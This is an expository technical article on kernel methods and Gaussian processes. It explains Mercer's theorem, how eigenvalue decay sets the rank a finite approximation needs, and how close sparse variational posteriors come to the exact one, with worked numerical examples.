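# What kernel and Gaussian-process theory guarantees about finite-rank models and neural networks

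## What are kernels, Gaussian processes and finite-rank models?

Kernel methods and Gaussian processes both estimate an unknown function from a finite number of measurements. For example, a geologist who has drilled at forty sites may want to estimate the ore grade between them, or an engineer may be able to run a slow simulation only a few times and need to predict its output for other inputs. Both approaches start from a kernel, a function of two inputs that measures how similar the unknown function's values at those inputs are likely to be. Gaussian processes treat the unknown function as random and compute its distribution given the measurements. The standard textbook on them is *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* by Rasmussen and Williams (2006). Kernel methods look for a smooth function that fits the data well, without using probability. The two approaches often give identical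 predictions, and *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* by Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025) explains why in detail.

Exact calculation with these methods takes a great deal of computation on large datasets, so practitioners approximate them with a limited number of basis functions, which are fixed curves that the model can only scale and add together. The number of basis functions is the rank of the approximation, and theorems bound the error that a given rank causes. Under particular conditions, very wide neural networks also behave as kernel methods, so part of the theory applies to them.

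### Kernels and Gaussian processes

A symmetric function k(x, x') is a kernel if, for every n, all inputs x_1, …, x_n and all numbers c_1, …, c_n, the double sum of c_i c_j k(x_i, x_j) is at least zero. The reason for this condition is that if k(x, x') is the covariance between f(x) and f(x') for a random function f, the double sum is the variance of c_1 f(x_1) + … + c_n f(x_n), which cannot be negative. The n-by-n matrix of values k(x_i, x_j) is called the kernel matrix, K.

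The squared-exponential kernel, exp(−‖x − x'‖²/γ²), falls from 1 towards 0 as two inputs move apart, and γ sets how far apart they must be for it to fall by a given amount. Matérn kernels have a length scale h and a parameter α that controls smoothness. At α = ½ the Matérn kernel is the Laplace kernel, exp(−‖x − x'‖/h), which has a kink where the two inputs coincide. As α goes to infinity, the Matérn kernel approaches the squared-exponential kernel. Researchers have also built kernels for strings, graphs and molecules, so inputs don't have to be points in space.

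A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A mean function, usually zero, and a kernel specify it completely. The distribution before observing any data is called the prior. The kernel determines properties of the functions drawn from it, such as their smoothness. Draws from a squared-exponential prior are infinitely differentiable, while draws from a Matérn prior have a finite smoothness that increases with the kernel parameter α.

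### Regression with two observations

Suppose that each observation is y_i = f₀(x_i) + ε_i, where f₀ is the true function and the errors ε_i are independent Gaussian noise with variance σ². Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the distribution of the function given the data, and the posterior is again a Gaussian process. Write κ(x) for the column of values k(x, x_1), …, k(x, x_n), which link a new input x to the old ones. The posterior mean and variance at x are

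mean: μ(x) = κ(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance: v(x) = k(x, x) − κ(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ κ(x)

With two data points, the calculation can be done by hand. We use the Laplace kernel k(x, x') = 2^(−|x − x'|), which halves with every unit of distance. The observations are 1 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1, and the noise variance σ² is 0.5. The matrix K has 1 on its diagonal and 0.5 off it, so K + σ²I has 1.5 on the diagonal and 0.5 off it. Its inverse has 0.75 on the diagonal and −0.25 off it.

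To predict at x = 2, we first compute κ(2) = (¼, ½), since this input lies two units from the first observation and one from the second. Multiplying by the inverse gives the weights 1/16 and 5/16. The mean is then 1/16 × 1 + 5/16 × 2 = 11/16, or about 0.69. The variance is 1 − (¼ × 1/16 + ½ × 5/16) = 53/64, or about 0.83. A 95% interval, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, runs from about −1.10 to 2.47.

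The same steps at x = 1 give a mean of 1.375 and a variance of 0.31. The mean is well below the observed 2 because the observation is noisy and the prior mean of zero pulls the estimate down. That observation alone would give a mean of 1.33, and the neighbouring value of 1 raises it slightly. Far from the data, κ(x) approaches 0, so the mean and variance return to their prior values of 0 and 1.

The variance does not depend on the observed values 1 and 2, which affect only the mean. If they had been 100 and −200, the variance at x = 2 would still be 0.83.

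### The same prediction without probability

Kernel ridge regression reaches the same curve by another route. It picks the function f that minimises

(1/n) Σ (f(x_i) − y_i)² + ρ‖f‖²

where the first term measures misfit and the second penalises roughness, with a constant ρ to set the balance. The norm ‖f‖ belongs to the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. To construct this space, start with all finite weighted sums of the functions k(·, x_i), each of which is the kernel with one input held fixed. If f has weights a_i, its squared norm is the double sum of a_i a_j k(x_i, x_j). Then add the limits of convergent sequences of such sums. Every kernel has exactly one RKHS.

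The word "reproducing" means that the inner product of f with k(·, x) equals f(x). It follows that |f(x)| is at most ‖f‖ times the square root of k(x, x), so two functions that are close in the norm are close at every point. The norm also measures roughness. Kanagawa and colleagues explain that, for a Matérn kernel, the norm is equivalent up to constants to the combined size of the function and its derivatives up to order α + d/2, where d is the number of input dimensions (this is simplest to state when that order is a whole number). A function that wiggles has large derivatives and therefore a large norm.

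The minimisation is over a space that is usually infinite-dimensional, but its solution is a weighted sum of n functions, k(·, x_1) to k(·, x_n). Any part of f orthogonal to these functions is zero at every data point, so it increases the norm without changing the fit. Solving for the weights gives the prediction κ(x)ᵀ (K + nρI)⁻¹ y at x. This equals the Gaussian-process posterior mean if ρ = σ²/n, an equivalence known since Kimeldorf and Wahba (1970).

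In the example ρ is ¼, and the solution is ¼ k(·, 0) + 1¼ k(·, 1). It misses the two observations by 1/8 and 5/8 and has a squared norm of 1.94. The function 2k(·, 1) goes through both observations exactly, but its squared norm is 4. The kernel ridge regression objective is 0.69 for the smoother curve and 1.00 for the exact fit, so minimizing it gives the smoother curve despite the misses.

Both views give the same predictions, but the Bayesian view adds a posterior variance v(x) and the RKHS view adds a worst-case error bound. With noise-free data, the posterior standard deviation at x equals the largest error the prediction can make there over all functions of norm at most 1. If the true function f₀ is in the RKHS, the error at x is therefore at most ‖f₀‖ times the posterior standard deviation. In the example, the standard deviation at x = 2 would be 0.87 without noise, so a true function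 of norm 3 could differ from the prediction there by at most 2.6. With noise, the square root of v(x) + σ² is the largest error in predicting a new noisy observation when the function and the noise together have norm at most 1.

The bound requires f₀ to be in the RKHS and needs a limit on ‖f₀‖, which the data do not supply. If the RKHS is infinite-dimensional, a function drawn from the Gaussian process falls outside it with probability one, because draws are rougher than the functions in the space. The Bayesian average and the worst-case bound therefore have the same value but apply to different functions. The difference is smaller than it sounds, since under suitable conditions the draws lie in a slightly larger RKHS, and kernel ridge regression can learn functions outside its own RKHS.

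### Mercer's theorem and rank

A kernel also has a description as a sum of simple pieces, and finite-rank approximation begins there. Choose a distribution ν for the inputs and look for functions φ_j that keep their shape under averaging against the kernel, so that the integral of k(x, x') φ_j(x') over x' with respect to ν equals λ_j φ_j(x). The φ_j are the eigenfunctions of the kernel, orthonormal under ν, and the λ_j are its eigenvalues, in decreasing order. Mercer's theorem states that

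k(x, x') = λ_1 φ_1(x) φ_1(x') + λ_2 φ_2(x) φ_2(x') + …

for a continuous kernel on a compact space (a closed and bounded region, for instance), provided that ν leaves no part of the space without probability. The sum converges uniformly over all pairs of inputs.

A draw from the Gaussian process can likewise be written as the sum over j of Z_j √λ_j φ_j(x), where the Z_j are independent standard Gaussian variables. This is the Karhunen–Loève expansion. Each eigenvalue λ_j is therefore the prior variance along the basis function φ_j. If the sum is cut off after m terms, the mean squared error, averaged over the inputs, equals the sum of the remaining eigenvalues.

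Brownian motion on the interval from 0 to 1 has a kernel equal to the smaller of x and x'. Under uniformly distributed inputs, the eigenfunctions are √2 sin((j − ½)πx), with eigenvalues 1/((j − ½)²π²). The eigenvalues add up to ½, and the first is 0.405, or 81% of the total. The first three sine waves together account for 93% of the prior variance, even though the random curves are very jagged. The remaining 7% is spread over infinitely many terms.

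The expansion also shows why draws fall outside the RKHS. A function with coefficients c_j on the φ_j has squared RKHS norm Σ_j c_j²/λ_j. For a random draw, each term is Z_j², which averages 1, so the expected sum of the first m terms is m, and m has no upper limit. Kanagawa and colleagues caution that this argument is heuristic; the proof uses Driscoll's theorem.

The rank of a kernel is the number of its non-zero eigenvalues. The kernel k(x, x') = xx' on the real line has rank one, since it produces only straight lines through the origin. Squared-exponential and Matérn kernels have infinite rank on any interval. Their eigenvalues fall at a rate that depends on the kernel's smoothness, and this rate determines how many terms are worth keeping.

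### Why rank matters, and where to cut

Exact inference with n observations stores an n-by-n matrix and takes time proportional to n³ to invert it, so ten times the data takes a thousand times as long. *A Unifying View of Sparse Approximate Gaussian Process Regression* (Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen, 2005) put the limit of a simple implementation at a few thousand observations. Computers have improved since, but the matrix for 100,000 observations has ten billion entries, which take up about 80 gigabytes at double precision. These time and memory requirements were the original practical reason for using low-rank approximations. Sparse methods, which summarise the data through m quantities, typically need time proportional to nm² and memory proportional to nm (Bauer, van der Wilk and Rasmussen, 2016, *Understanding Probabilistic Sparse Gaussian Process Approximations*). With 100,000 observations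 and m = 1,000, that cuts the time by a factor of roughly ten thousand.

We can limit a model's rank in two places, and the first is the prior. A modeller can keep only the first m terms of the Mercer expansion, or pick m "inducing inputs" and allow only weighted sums of the kernel functions centred there. Both give a Gaussian process of rank m, which Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen call degenerate. Every function it can produce is a weighted sum of the same m functions.

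The other place to impose a finite rank is the posterior. The modeller keeps the full prior but lets the data affect the posterior only through m inducing variables, such as the function's values at the inducing inputs. The approximate posterior gives these variables a Gaussian distribution and follows the prior conditional on them everywhere else. The update from the data then has rank m, while the prior keeps its infinite rank. *Variational Learning of Inducing Variables in Sparse Gaussian Processes* (Titsias, 2009) introduced the best-known version.

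In the two-point example with a single inducing input at x = 1 (m = 1), both approximations have the same mean, a multiple of 2^(−|x − 1|), but their variances differ greatly.

| Input x | Exact mean | Rank-one mean | Exact variance | Variance, truncated prior | Variance, full prior kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1.38 | 1.43 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
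| 11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

At x = 11, ten units from the nearest observation, the truncated prior gives a variance of almost zero, because the model contains only multiples of one curve and that curve is almost zero there. Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen describe this overconfidence as a general problem of linear models with few weights. Keeping the full prior fixes the overconfidence far from the data but leaves other errors. At x = 0 the variance is 0.82 when it should be 0.31, because one summary at x = 1 retains little of the information from the observation at x = 0.

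Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen nevertheless favoured reading every sparse method as exact inference with a changed prior, because this exposes the assumptions about the function. *Sparse GPs*, a blog post from the company Secondmind, argues against building approximations that way. If a changed-prior method predicts badly, the user cannot tell whether to replace the kernel or add inducing inputs, because both are part of the model. In the posterior approach, the inducing inputs belong only to the approximation, and adding more can only bring it closer to the exact posterior, provided their settings are optimised for each number of inputs. This is a strong argument for anyone who wants theorems, because the exact posterior stays fixed and the error can be measured against it.

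The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an approximate distribution Q with density q and a target P with density p, KL(Q‖P) is the average of log(q/p) over draws from Q. It is never negative, is zero only when Q and P are equal, and generally changes value when Q and P are swapped. Titsias's method chooses the inducing inputs by minimising this divergence from the exact posterior. Matthews, Hensman and colleagues (2016) showed in *On Sparse Variational Methods and the Kullback-Leibler Divergence between Stochastic Processes* that the divergence is well defined for whole random functions, not only for their values at finitely many inputs.

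In the example, the divergence is 0.39 for the approximation that keeps the full prior and infinite for the truncated prior. It is infinite because all of the truncated model's functions are multiples of one curve, and the exact posterior gives that set of functions probability zero. Burt, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2020), in *Convergence of Sparse Variational Inference in Gaussian Processes Regression*, proved a bound on predictions that applies when the divergence is 0.1 or less, so it does not cover the value of 0.39. At a divergence of 0.005, the bound puts the approximate mean at any input within a tenth of a posterior standard deviation of the exact mean, and the variance within about 17% of the exact variance.

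### Three meanings of "guarantee"

A small KL divergence guarantees that the approximate posterior is close to the exact one, which requires the full n³ calculation. The guarantee doesn't involve the true function f₀, so a close approximation shares the exact model's strengths and faults.

Even a perfect approximation to the exact posterior mean may be far from f₀, because the exact mean may itself be far off if the kernel suits f₀ badly. Conversely, according to Secondmind, an older sparse method called FITC, which changes the prior, sometimes predicts better than the exact Gaussian process it approximates. The difference between the two still counts as approximation error, even when it improves the prediction.

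A credible set is a set of values or functions to which the posterior assigns a stated probability, such as 95%. Its coverage is how often such sets contain the truth over repeated datasets. Coverage can differ from the stated probability, and an accurate prediction can have an interval that is much too narrow or too wide. The posterior variance does not depend on the observed values, so the interval at x = 2 has the same width whether the data are 1 and 2 or 100 and −200, even though the second pair is extremely implausible under a prior with variance 1. Kanagawa and colleagues warn that the intervals will not be well calibrated unless f₀ is a draw from the chosen prior, so the user must fit the kernel or its parameters to the observed values.

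All three kinds of theorem hold only for a particular kernel, input distribution and noise model. The kernel fixes the prior and the RKHS. The input distribution is easier to overlook because, as Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen point out, a Gaussian-process model describes outputs given inputs and does not model where the inputs come from. But the eigenvalues depend on the input distribution ν. With equal weight on the two inputs 0 and 1, the kernel in the example has eigenvalues 0.75 and 0.25. If the second input is moved to 0.01 and the formula for k stays the same, the eigenvalues become 0.997 and 0.003, so a single basis function nearly suffices. If it is moved to 10, they are almost equal and neither basis function can be dropped. For this reason, the sharpest result of Burt and colleagues on the squared-exponential kernel assumes that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution or stay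 within a bounded region.

The noise model matters most for the intervals. The formulas above require independent Gaussian errors of known variance. An analyst who set σ² to zero in the example would report a variance of 0 at x = 1, where the correct figure under the model is 0.31. Gaussian-process predictions can still converge to the true function when the noise is not Gaussian, but this does not guarantee correct intervals.

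## How does smoothness determine the rank a kernel needs?

A model with m basis functions cannot reproduce a Gaussian process whose kernel has infinitely many non-zero eigenvalues. Any choice of m functions misses some of the prior variance, and the eigenvalues λ_j determine the smallest amount missed. For a smooth kernel in one dimension, the eigenvalues fall so fast that ten functions can be enough. A rough kernel, or one with high-dimensional inputs, can require thousands or millions.

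### The best m functions on average

Cutting the Mercer expansion after m terms leaves a mean squared error, averaged over the inputs, of λ_(m+1) + λ_(m+2) + …. Santin and Schaback (2014), in *Approximation of Eigenfunctions in Kernel-based Spaces*, proved that no other m functions from the RKHS give a smaller error. To see why, let V be the space spanned by any m functions in the RKHS. Each scaled eigenfunction √λ_j φ_j has RKHS norm 1, and its projection onto V retains a fraction q_j of its squared norm. These fractions add up to m, and V accounts for a variance of q_1λ_1 + q_2λ_2 + …. Since no q_j can exceed 1, this variance is largest when q_j is 1 for the m largest eigenvalues and 0 for the rest, as in the truncated Mercer expansion.

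The same result limits what m noise-free measurements of the function can achieve, because measuring f at x_1, …, x_m amounts to choosing the m functions k(·, x_i). For Brownian motion on [0, 1], the best single measurement is at x = ¾ and reduces the average variance from ½ to 0.125, while the first sine wave of the Mercer expansion reduces it to 0.095. With m measurements in the best positions, the remaining average variance is 1/(6m + 2), compared with roughly 1/(π²m) for m sine waves. Matching the accuracy of the eigenfunctions therefore takes about 64% more measurements. Using measurements is often still worthwhile, because the eigenfunctions have no closed form for most kernels and input distributions.

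The best rank-m approximation to a dataset's kernel matrix K keeps the m largest eigenvalues of K and their eigenvectors, and its error is the sum of the remaining eigenvalues. Burt and colleagues show that if every input follows the distribution that defines the λ_j, the expected average error (the error divided by n) is at most the tail sum, even if the inputs aren't independent. This is because evaluating the truncated Mercer expansion at the data points gives a rank-m matrix whose expected average error is exactly the tail sum, and the best rank-m matrix has an error no larger than that. The tail sum therefore gives an upper bound on the expected average error before any data is collected.

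### Kolmogorov widths and the worst case

The average error can be small even when the error for particular functions is large. Each function of RKHS norm at most 1 has a best approximation in a given m-dimensional space V, and the worst-case error of V is the largest root-mean-square error over the inputs among these approximations. The Kolmogorov width is the smallest worst-case error that any choice of V can achieve. It equals √λ_(m+1), and the span of the first m eigenfunctions attains it.

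For the upper bound, suppose that f has coefficients c_j on the eigenfunctions and that its squared norm Σ c_j²/λ_j is at most 1. Keeping only the first m terms leaves a squared error of Σ c_j² over j > m. Each c_j² in that sum is at most λ_(m+1) times c_j²/λ_j, so the total is at most λ_(m+1). For the lower bound, let V be any space of dimension m. The first m + 1 eigenfunctions span a space of higher dimension, so it contains a function g of norm 1 that is orthogonal to V. The best approximation to g in V is zero, so the squared error is the mean square of g. This is at least λ_(m+1), because all of g's coefficients belong to eigenvalues of at least that size.

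The width limits every method whose output lies in a fixed m-dimensional space, such as polynomials, splines with fixed knots, or kernel functions centred at fixed inputs. It does not apply to methods that choose their m functions to suit f, such as splines with movable knots.

For Brownian motion the width, or worst-case error, is 1/((m + ½)π), which is 0.030 at m = 10. A random draw has a larger root-mean-square error at the same rank, 0.10, because draws are rougher than the functions in the RKHS.

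Jordão and Menegatto (2018), in *Kolmogorov widths on the sphere via eigenvalue estimates for Hölderian integral operators*, used the same link for inputs on a sphere. They assumed a generalised Hölder condition, which limits how abruptly the kernel's values can change, and derived how fast the eigenvalues must fall. That rate gave them an upper bound on the widths.

### Why smoother kernels have faster decay

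The connection is easiest to see in a family of periodic kernels that Kanagawa and colleagues use as an example. Inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the two ends of the interval are joined. The eigenfunctions are the constant function and the sine and cosine waves with 1, 2, 3, … full cycles. The kernel of order r has an RKHS of functions with r square-integrable derivatives, and the two waves with c cycles both have eigenvalue c^(−2r). Differentiating such a wave r times multiplies its amplitude by (2πc)^r. If the norm penalises the squared r-th derivative, the wave's squared norm is therefore proportional to c^(2r), and the eigenvalue is the reciprocal of that squared norm.

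Keeping the constant and the first five pairs of waves gives m = 11. This leaves out 8.5% of the variance for r = 1, 0.12% for r = 2 and 0.0025% for r = 3. The three kernels have the same eigenfunctions and differ only in how fast their eigenvalues fall.

A similar argument works for stationary kernels, which depend only on the difference x − x', even when they are not periodic. By Bochner's theorem, a continuous stationary kernel is a mixture of waves, and its spectral density S(ω) is the weight of the waves with frequency ω. Averaging a wave against the kernel multiplies it by a number proportional to S(ω), so the waves are approximate eigenfunctions with eigenvalues approximately proportional to S(ω). In a bounded region of d dimensions, the number of distinguishable waves with frequency below R grows in proportion to R^d, so the j-th eigenvalue should be about the size of S at a frequency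 proportional to j^(1/d).

Widom's theorem (1963) makes this count precise. Suppose the inputs have density p on a bounded region, and let S be the kernel's spectral density. As ε goes to zero, the number of eigenvalues larger than ε grows like the volume of the set of pairs (x, ω) for which p(x)S(ω) is larger than ε. The constants depend on the convention for the Fourier transform. A smooth kernel puts little weight on high frequencies, so this volume is small and few eigenvalues exceed ε.

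For a Matérn kernel with smoothness α, the spectral density falls as ‖ω‖^(−(2α+d)). Substituting j^(1/d) for the frequency gives

eigenvalues: λ_j of order j^(−(2α+d)/d)

tail sum after m terms: of order m^(−2α/d)

The Laplace kernel in one dimension has α = ½, so its eigenvalues fall as j^(−2) and its tail as 1/m. The Brownian motion kernel has the same rates, although it is not stationary.

Burt and colleagues list the conditions of Widom's theorem, one of which excludes the squared-exponential kernel. That condition requires the ratio of S at two high frequencies to be close to 1 whenever the difference between the frequencies is small compared with their size. Matérn kernels satisfy this. For the squared-exponential kernel with unit length-scale, S(ω) is proportional to exp(−ω²/2), so moving from ω to ω + 1 multiplies it by exp(−ω − ½), which goes to zero as ω grows. In 1964 Widom extended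 the analysis to more stationary kernels, for uniformly distributed inputs.

### Ten terms or three thousand

With Gaussian inputs there is no need for an asymptotic theorem, because the squared-exponential kernel then has exact eigenvalues. Take k(x, x') = exp(−(x − x')²/(2ℓ²)) in one dimension, with length-scale ℓ, and inputs from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance w². Set a = 1/(4w²) and b = 1/(2ℓ²), and then A = a + b + √(a² + 2ab) and B = b/A. The eigenvalues are

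λ_j = √(2a/A) · B^(j−1)

so each is a fixed fraction B of the one before. (The formula in Burt and colleagues has 4ab in place of 2ab. This is a misprint, since the eigenvalues would then not add up to the prior variance.)

For ℓ = 1 and w = 1, a is 0.25, b is 0.5, A is 1.309 and B is 0.382. The first three eigenvalues are 0.618, 0.236 and 0.090. The full set of eigenvalues sums to 1, and those after the first m sum to exactly B^m. At m = 10 that is 0.000066, less than 0.01% of the variance.

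Widom's count gives nearly the right rate of eigenvalue decay even in this excluded case. The pairs (x, ω) with p(x)S(ω) above ε fill an ellipse whose area grows in proportion to log(1/ε), so each eigenvalue should be a constant fraction of the last. That fraction works out to 1/e, or 0.368, while the exact value is 0.382.

An m-term expansion of Brownian motion leaves out a fraction 2/(π²m) of its variance. This fraction is 0.02 at m = 10, and reducing it to 0.000066 takes about 3,000 terms. The table gives the number of terms each process needs.

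| Share of variance left out | Squared-exponential, Gaussian inputs | Brownian motion, uniform inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 2 |
| 1% | 5 | 21 |
| 0.1% | 8 | 203 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 2,027 |

The rough process is no harder to approximate at first. Its largest eigenvalue accounts for 81% of the variance, compared with 62% for the smooth kernel. But as the accuracy target tightens, each further tenfold reduction in error takes only two or three extra terms for the smooth kernel and ten times as many terms for the rough one.

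The length-scale also changes these numbers, but not the kind of decay. At ℓ = 0.1, B rises to 0.905, and leaving out only 0.01% of the variance takes 93 terms instead of 10. A short length-scale makes the draws wiggle more within the range of the data, though they are still infinitely differentiable. In a theorem that gives only a rate, such as "m of order log n", this factor is part of the unstated constant.

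### The cost of dimension

In d dimensions, the squared-exponential kernel is a product of d one-dimensional kernels. If the input coordinates are also independent Gaussians, its eigenvalues are products of one-dimensional eigenvalues. With unit length-scales and unit variances, each eigenvalue has the form 0.618^d × 0.382^t, where t is a non-negative whole number, and it occurs once for every way to write t as an ordered sum of d non-negative whole numbers. In one dimension, each eigenvalue occurs once. In ten dimensions, the eigenvalue for t = 1 occurs 10 times, for t = 2 it occurs 55 times, and for t = 5 it occurs 2,002 times. These repetitions slow the decay of the jth largest eigenvalue from exp(−cj) to roughly exp(−cj^(1/d)). Burt and colleagues give upper and lower bounds in which the constant in the exponent differs by a factor of d.

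For Matérn kernels, the tail after m terms is of order m^(−2α/d), so reducing it by a factor of ten takes 10^(d/(2α)) times as many terms.

| Input dimension d | Squared-exponential: terms needed to leave out 1% | Matérn, α = 3/2: factor for a tenfold smaller tail | Matérn, α = 5/2: factor for a tenfold smaller tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 25 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 117 | 10 | 4.0 |
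| 5 | about 2,400 | 46 | 10 |
| 10 | about 2.8 million | about 2,200 | 100 |

The Matérn exponent depends only on α/d, the ratio of smoothness to dimension, so smoothness must grow in proportion to dimension to keep the same rate.

The figure of 2.8 million depends heavily on holding the length-scale at 1. Typical distances between points grow as √d, so in ten dimensions a kernel with ℓ = 1 gives most pairs of points a correlation near zero. If the length-scale grows by the same factor, to √10, the number of terms drops to about 730. Burt and colleagues note that in practice many users fit a separate length-scale for each input dimension. If the function barely changes along some dimensions, their fitted length-scales tend to become large, which reduces the effective number of dimensions.

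These results don't require Gaussian inputs. In *Massively scalable Sinkhorn distances via the Nyström method*, Altschuler, Bach and colleagues (2018) bounded the rank needed to approximate the kernel matrix of any n points in a ball of radius R. Truncating the Taylor series of the kernel exp(−η‖x − x'‖²) at degree T gives a matrix whose rank is at most the number of monomials of degree up to T in d variables. Each entry has an error of at most (2ηR²)^(T+1)/(T+1)!. The factorial makes this error fall quickly as T grows, so the kernel is easy to approximate. With η = ½ and R = 1, truncating at degree 9 gives every entry to within 3 × 10⁻⁷, using 10 functions in one dimension and 92,378 in ten dimensions.

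### Data near a low-dimensional surface

Measured data usually vary in fewer dimensions than they are recorded in. For example, photographs of one object from different angles have one dimension per pixel, but only a few numbers are needed to describe the camera's position. The kernel's eigenvalues depend on the input distribution, so they can reflect this smaller number of dimensions.

Altschuler and colleagues proved this for the squared-exponential kernel when the data lie on a smooth closed surface of dimension k. For points anywhere in a d-dimensional ball, the rank needed to reach an accuracy τ grows at most as (log 1/τ)^d. On the surface, it grows at most as (log 1/τ)^(5k/2), up to constants that depend on the surface and the kernel but not on the number of points. Altschuler and colleagues think that the factor 5/2 comes from their method of proof and that a finer analysis could remove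 it. With that factor, the surface bound has the smaller exponent only if d is greater than 5k/2, which for a two-dimensional surface means more than five surrounding dimensions.

The theorem covers points exactly on the surface, but the Gaussian example suggests that a little scatter around it adds little to the rank needed. If the inputs' standard deviation along one direction is a tenth of the length-scale, the formula above gives B = 0.0098, so a single function carries 99% of the variance along that direction. The rank therefore depends mainly on the directions in which the inputs spread widely.

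Budzinskiy (2024), in *When big data actually are low-rank*, shows that the required rank can also be independent of the dimension d if error is measured entry by entry. For any stationary kernel, some matrix of rank proportional to log(n)/ε² matches every entry of the kernel matrix to within ε. The construction compresses long feature vectors with a random projection, which roughly preserves their inner products. Budzinskiy also shows that an earlier paper overstated its result when it claimed a dimension-free rank for a far broader class of smooth functions, because its proof contains constants that grow with the dimension.

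This result is weaker than it sounds. For the simplest case, a matrix of inner products with ε = 0.1, Budzinskiy calculates that the bound drops below n only from n = 18,964 onwards. At n = 100,000 it is still 21,713. Making ε ten times smaller multiplies the bound by a hundred. Matching every entry to within ε also doesn't guarantee capturing most of the variance. If all the inputs lie many length-scales apart, the kernel matrix is close to the identity. The identity matrix has entrywise approximations of this logarithmic rank, yet the best m basis functions still leave out a share 1 − m/n of its variance. Gaussian-process regression usually requires capturing the variance, so the dimension-free bound offers little help there.

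### Two meanings of "smoothness"

The eigenvalues also show how much rougher the draws from a Gaussian process are than the functions in its RKHS. The usual measure of roughness is Sobolev smoothness. For integer s, a function has smoothness s if its derivatives up to order s are square-integrable. For fractional s, the definition uses how fast the function's Fourier coefficients decay.

For a Matérn kernel, the RKHS consists of functions with smoothness α + d/2. To find how smooth draws from the prior are, Kanagawa and colleagues use a family of larger spaces, obtained by replacing each eigenvalue λ_j with λ_j^θ for some θ between 0 and 1. Smaller values of θ allow rougher functions. A draw belongs to the space with exponent θ, with probability one, exactly when the sum of λ_j^(1−θ) is finite. Matérn eigenvalues fall as j^(−(2α+d)/d), so the sum is finite when θ is less than 2α/(2α + d).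 For these values of θ, the space has smoothness θ(α + d/2), which is below α. Draws from a Matérn prior therefore have every smoothness less than α but not α itself, which makes them d/2 less smooth than functions in the RKHS.

In one dimension, draws are half a derivative less smooth than functions in the RKHS. For Brownian motion, the RKHS consists of functions with one square-integrable derivative, while the paths have smoothness just under ½ and no derivative anywhere. The gap grows with the dimension. For a Matérn kernel with α = 5/2 and ten inputs, draws have smoothness 2.5 and functions in the RKHS have smoothness 7.5. The posterior mean belongs to the RKHS, so it is far smoother than typical draws from the prior. The gap nearly disappears for the squared-exponential kernel, whose draws lie outside the RKHS but inside every larger space with θ below 1.

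The two levels of smoothness also explain why the two approximation errors decrease at different rates. The root-mean-square error for a random Matérn draw is the square root of the tail sum, of order m^(−α/d). The worst error over the unit ball of the RKHS is √λ_(m+1), of order m^(−(α+d/2)/d). Both have the form m^(−s/d), where s is the smoothness of the functions being approximated. This is why the worst-case error for Brownian motion fell as 1/m, while the root-mean-square error fell only as 1/√m.

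"The smoothness of the prior" can therefore mean α, the smoothness of its draws, or α + d/2, the smoothness of the functions in its RKHS. Work on Gaussian processes tends to use the first and work on kernel ridge regression the second, even though the two methods give the same predictions. Some theorems instead state the decay exponent of the eigenvalues, 1 + 2α/d. Anyone comparing these theorems has to convert to one convention before judging whether the prior suits the true function, whose smoothness β is a separate quantity. In ten dimensions, a true function with β = 5/2 is as smooth as the draws of the Matérn prior with α = 5/2, but has five fewer derivatives than its RKHS requires.

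## How close is a finite-rank posterior to the exact one?

The kernel's eigenvalues determine how much of the prior variance a model with m functions misses. The error in the posterior also depends on the number of observations and the noise, because many precise observations reveal fine detail that a small model cannot represent. The most complete theory of this error covers Titsias's 2009 variational method, which keeps the full prior and restricts only the update from the data. In a favourable case with one input variable, 17 well-chosen features can replace 10,000 observations with little loss.

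### The variational bound

Let f be the vector of function values at the n data points, and u the vector of m inducing variables. The exact posterior of the two is p(f | u, y) p(u | y), so the outputs y affect both the distribution of u and whatever remains uncertain about f once u is known. Titsias's method replaces this with

q(f, u) = p(f | u) q(u)

where p(f | u) comes from the prior and q(u) is a Gaussian distribution still to be chosen. The approximation is exact if u captures everything that the data reveal about f.

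The best q(u) minimises the KL divergence from q to the exact posterior. By Bayes' rule, that posterior equals p(y | f) p(f | u) p(u) / p(y). In the ratio of q to the posterior, the factor p(f | u) cancels, which leaves

KL = log p(y) − L

where L is the average of log p(y | f) under q, minus the KL divergence from q(u) to the prior p(u). The quantity p(y), called the evidence, is the density that the model assigns to the observed outputs. Since the divergence is never negative, L never exceeds log p(y), hence its name, the evidence lower bound. The evidence does not depend on q, so any increase in L reduces the divergence by the same amount. The method can therefore minimise its distance from a posterior that it never computes.

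With Gaussian noise the best q(u) has a closed form, and the bound becomes

L = log N(y; 0, Q + σ²I) − t/(2σ²)

where N(y; 0, C) is the density at y of a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance C. The matrix Q is the rank-m approximation to the kernel matrix K that the inducing variables produce. The number t is the trace of K − Q, the sum of its diagonal entries. Each diagonal entry is the prior variance left at one data point when u is known, so t is the total unexplained variance at the data.

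In the two-point example, an inducing input at x = 1 leaves a variance of 0.75 at x = 0 and none at x = 1. So t is 0.75, and with σ² = 0.5 the penalty t/(2σ²) is also 0.75. The first term of L is −3.20, so L is −3.95. The exact log evidence is −3.56, which exceeds L by 0.39, the divergence found earlier. Without the penalty, L would not be a lower bound, since −3.20 is larger than −3.56.

Computing log p(y) is infeasible on a large dataset, but in 2014 Titsias published an upper bound on it that takes no longer to compute than L. The bound drops the penalty and adds t to the noise variance in the term that measures fit. The divergence is at most the difference between this upper bound and L. In the example, that difference is 1.18, three times the true divergence. Many users add inducing inputs until L stops rising, but Burt and colleagues warn that this can mislead, because one more input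 may help little even when several well-placed ones would help a lot.

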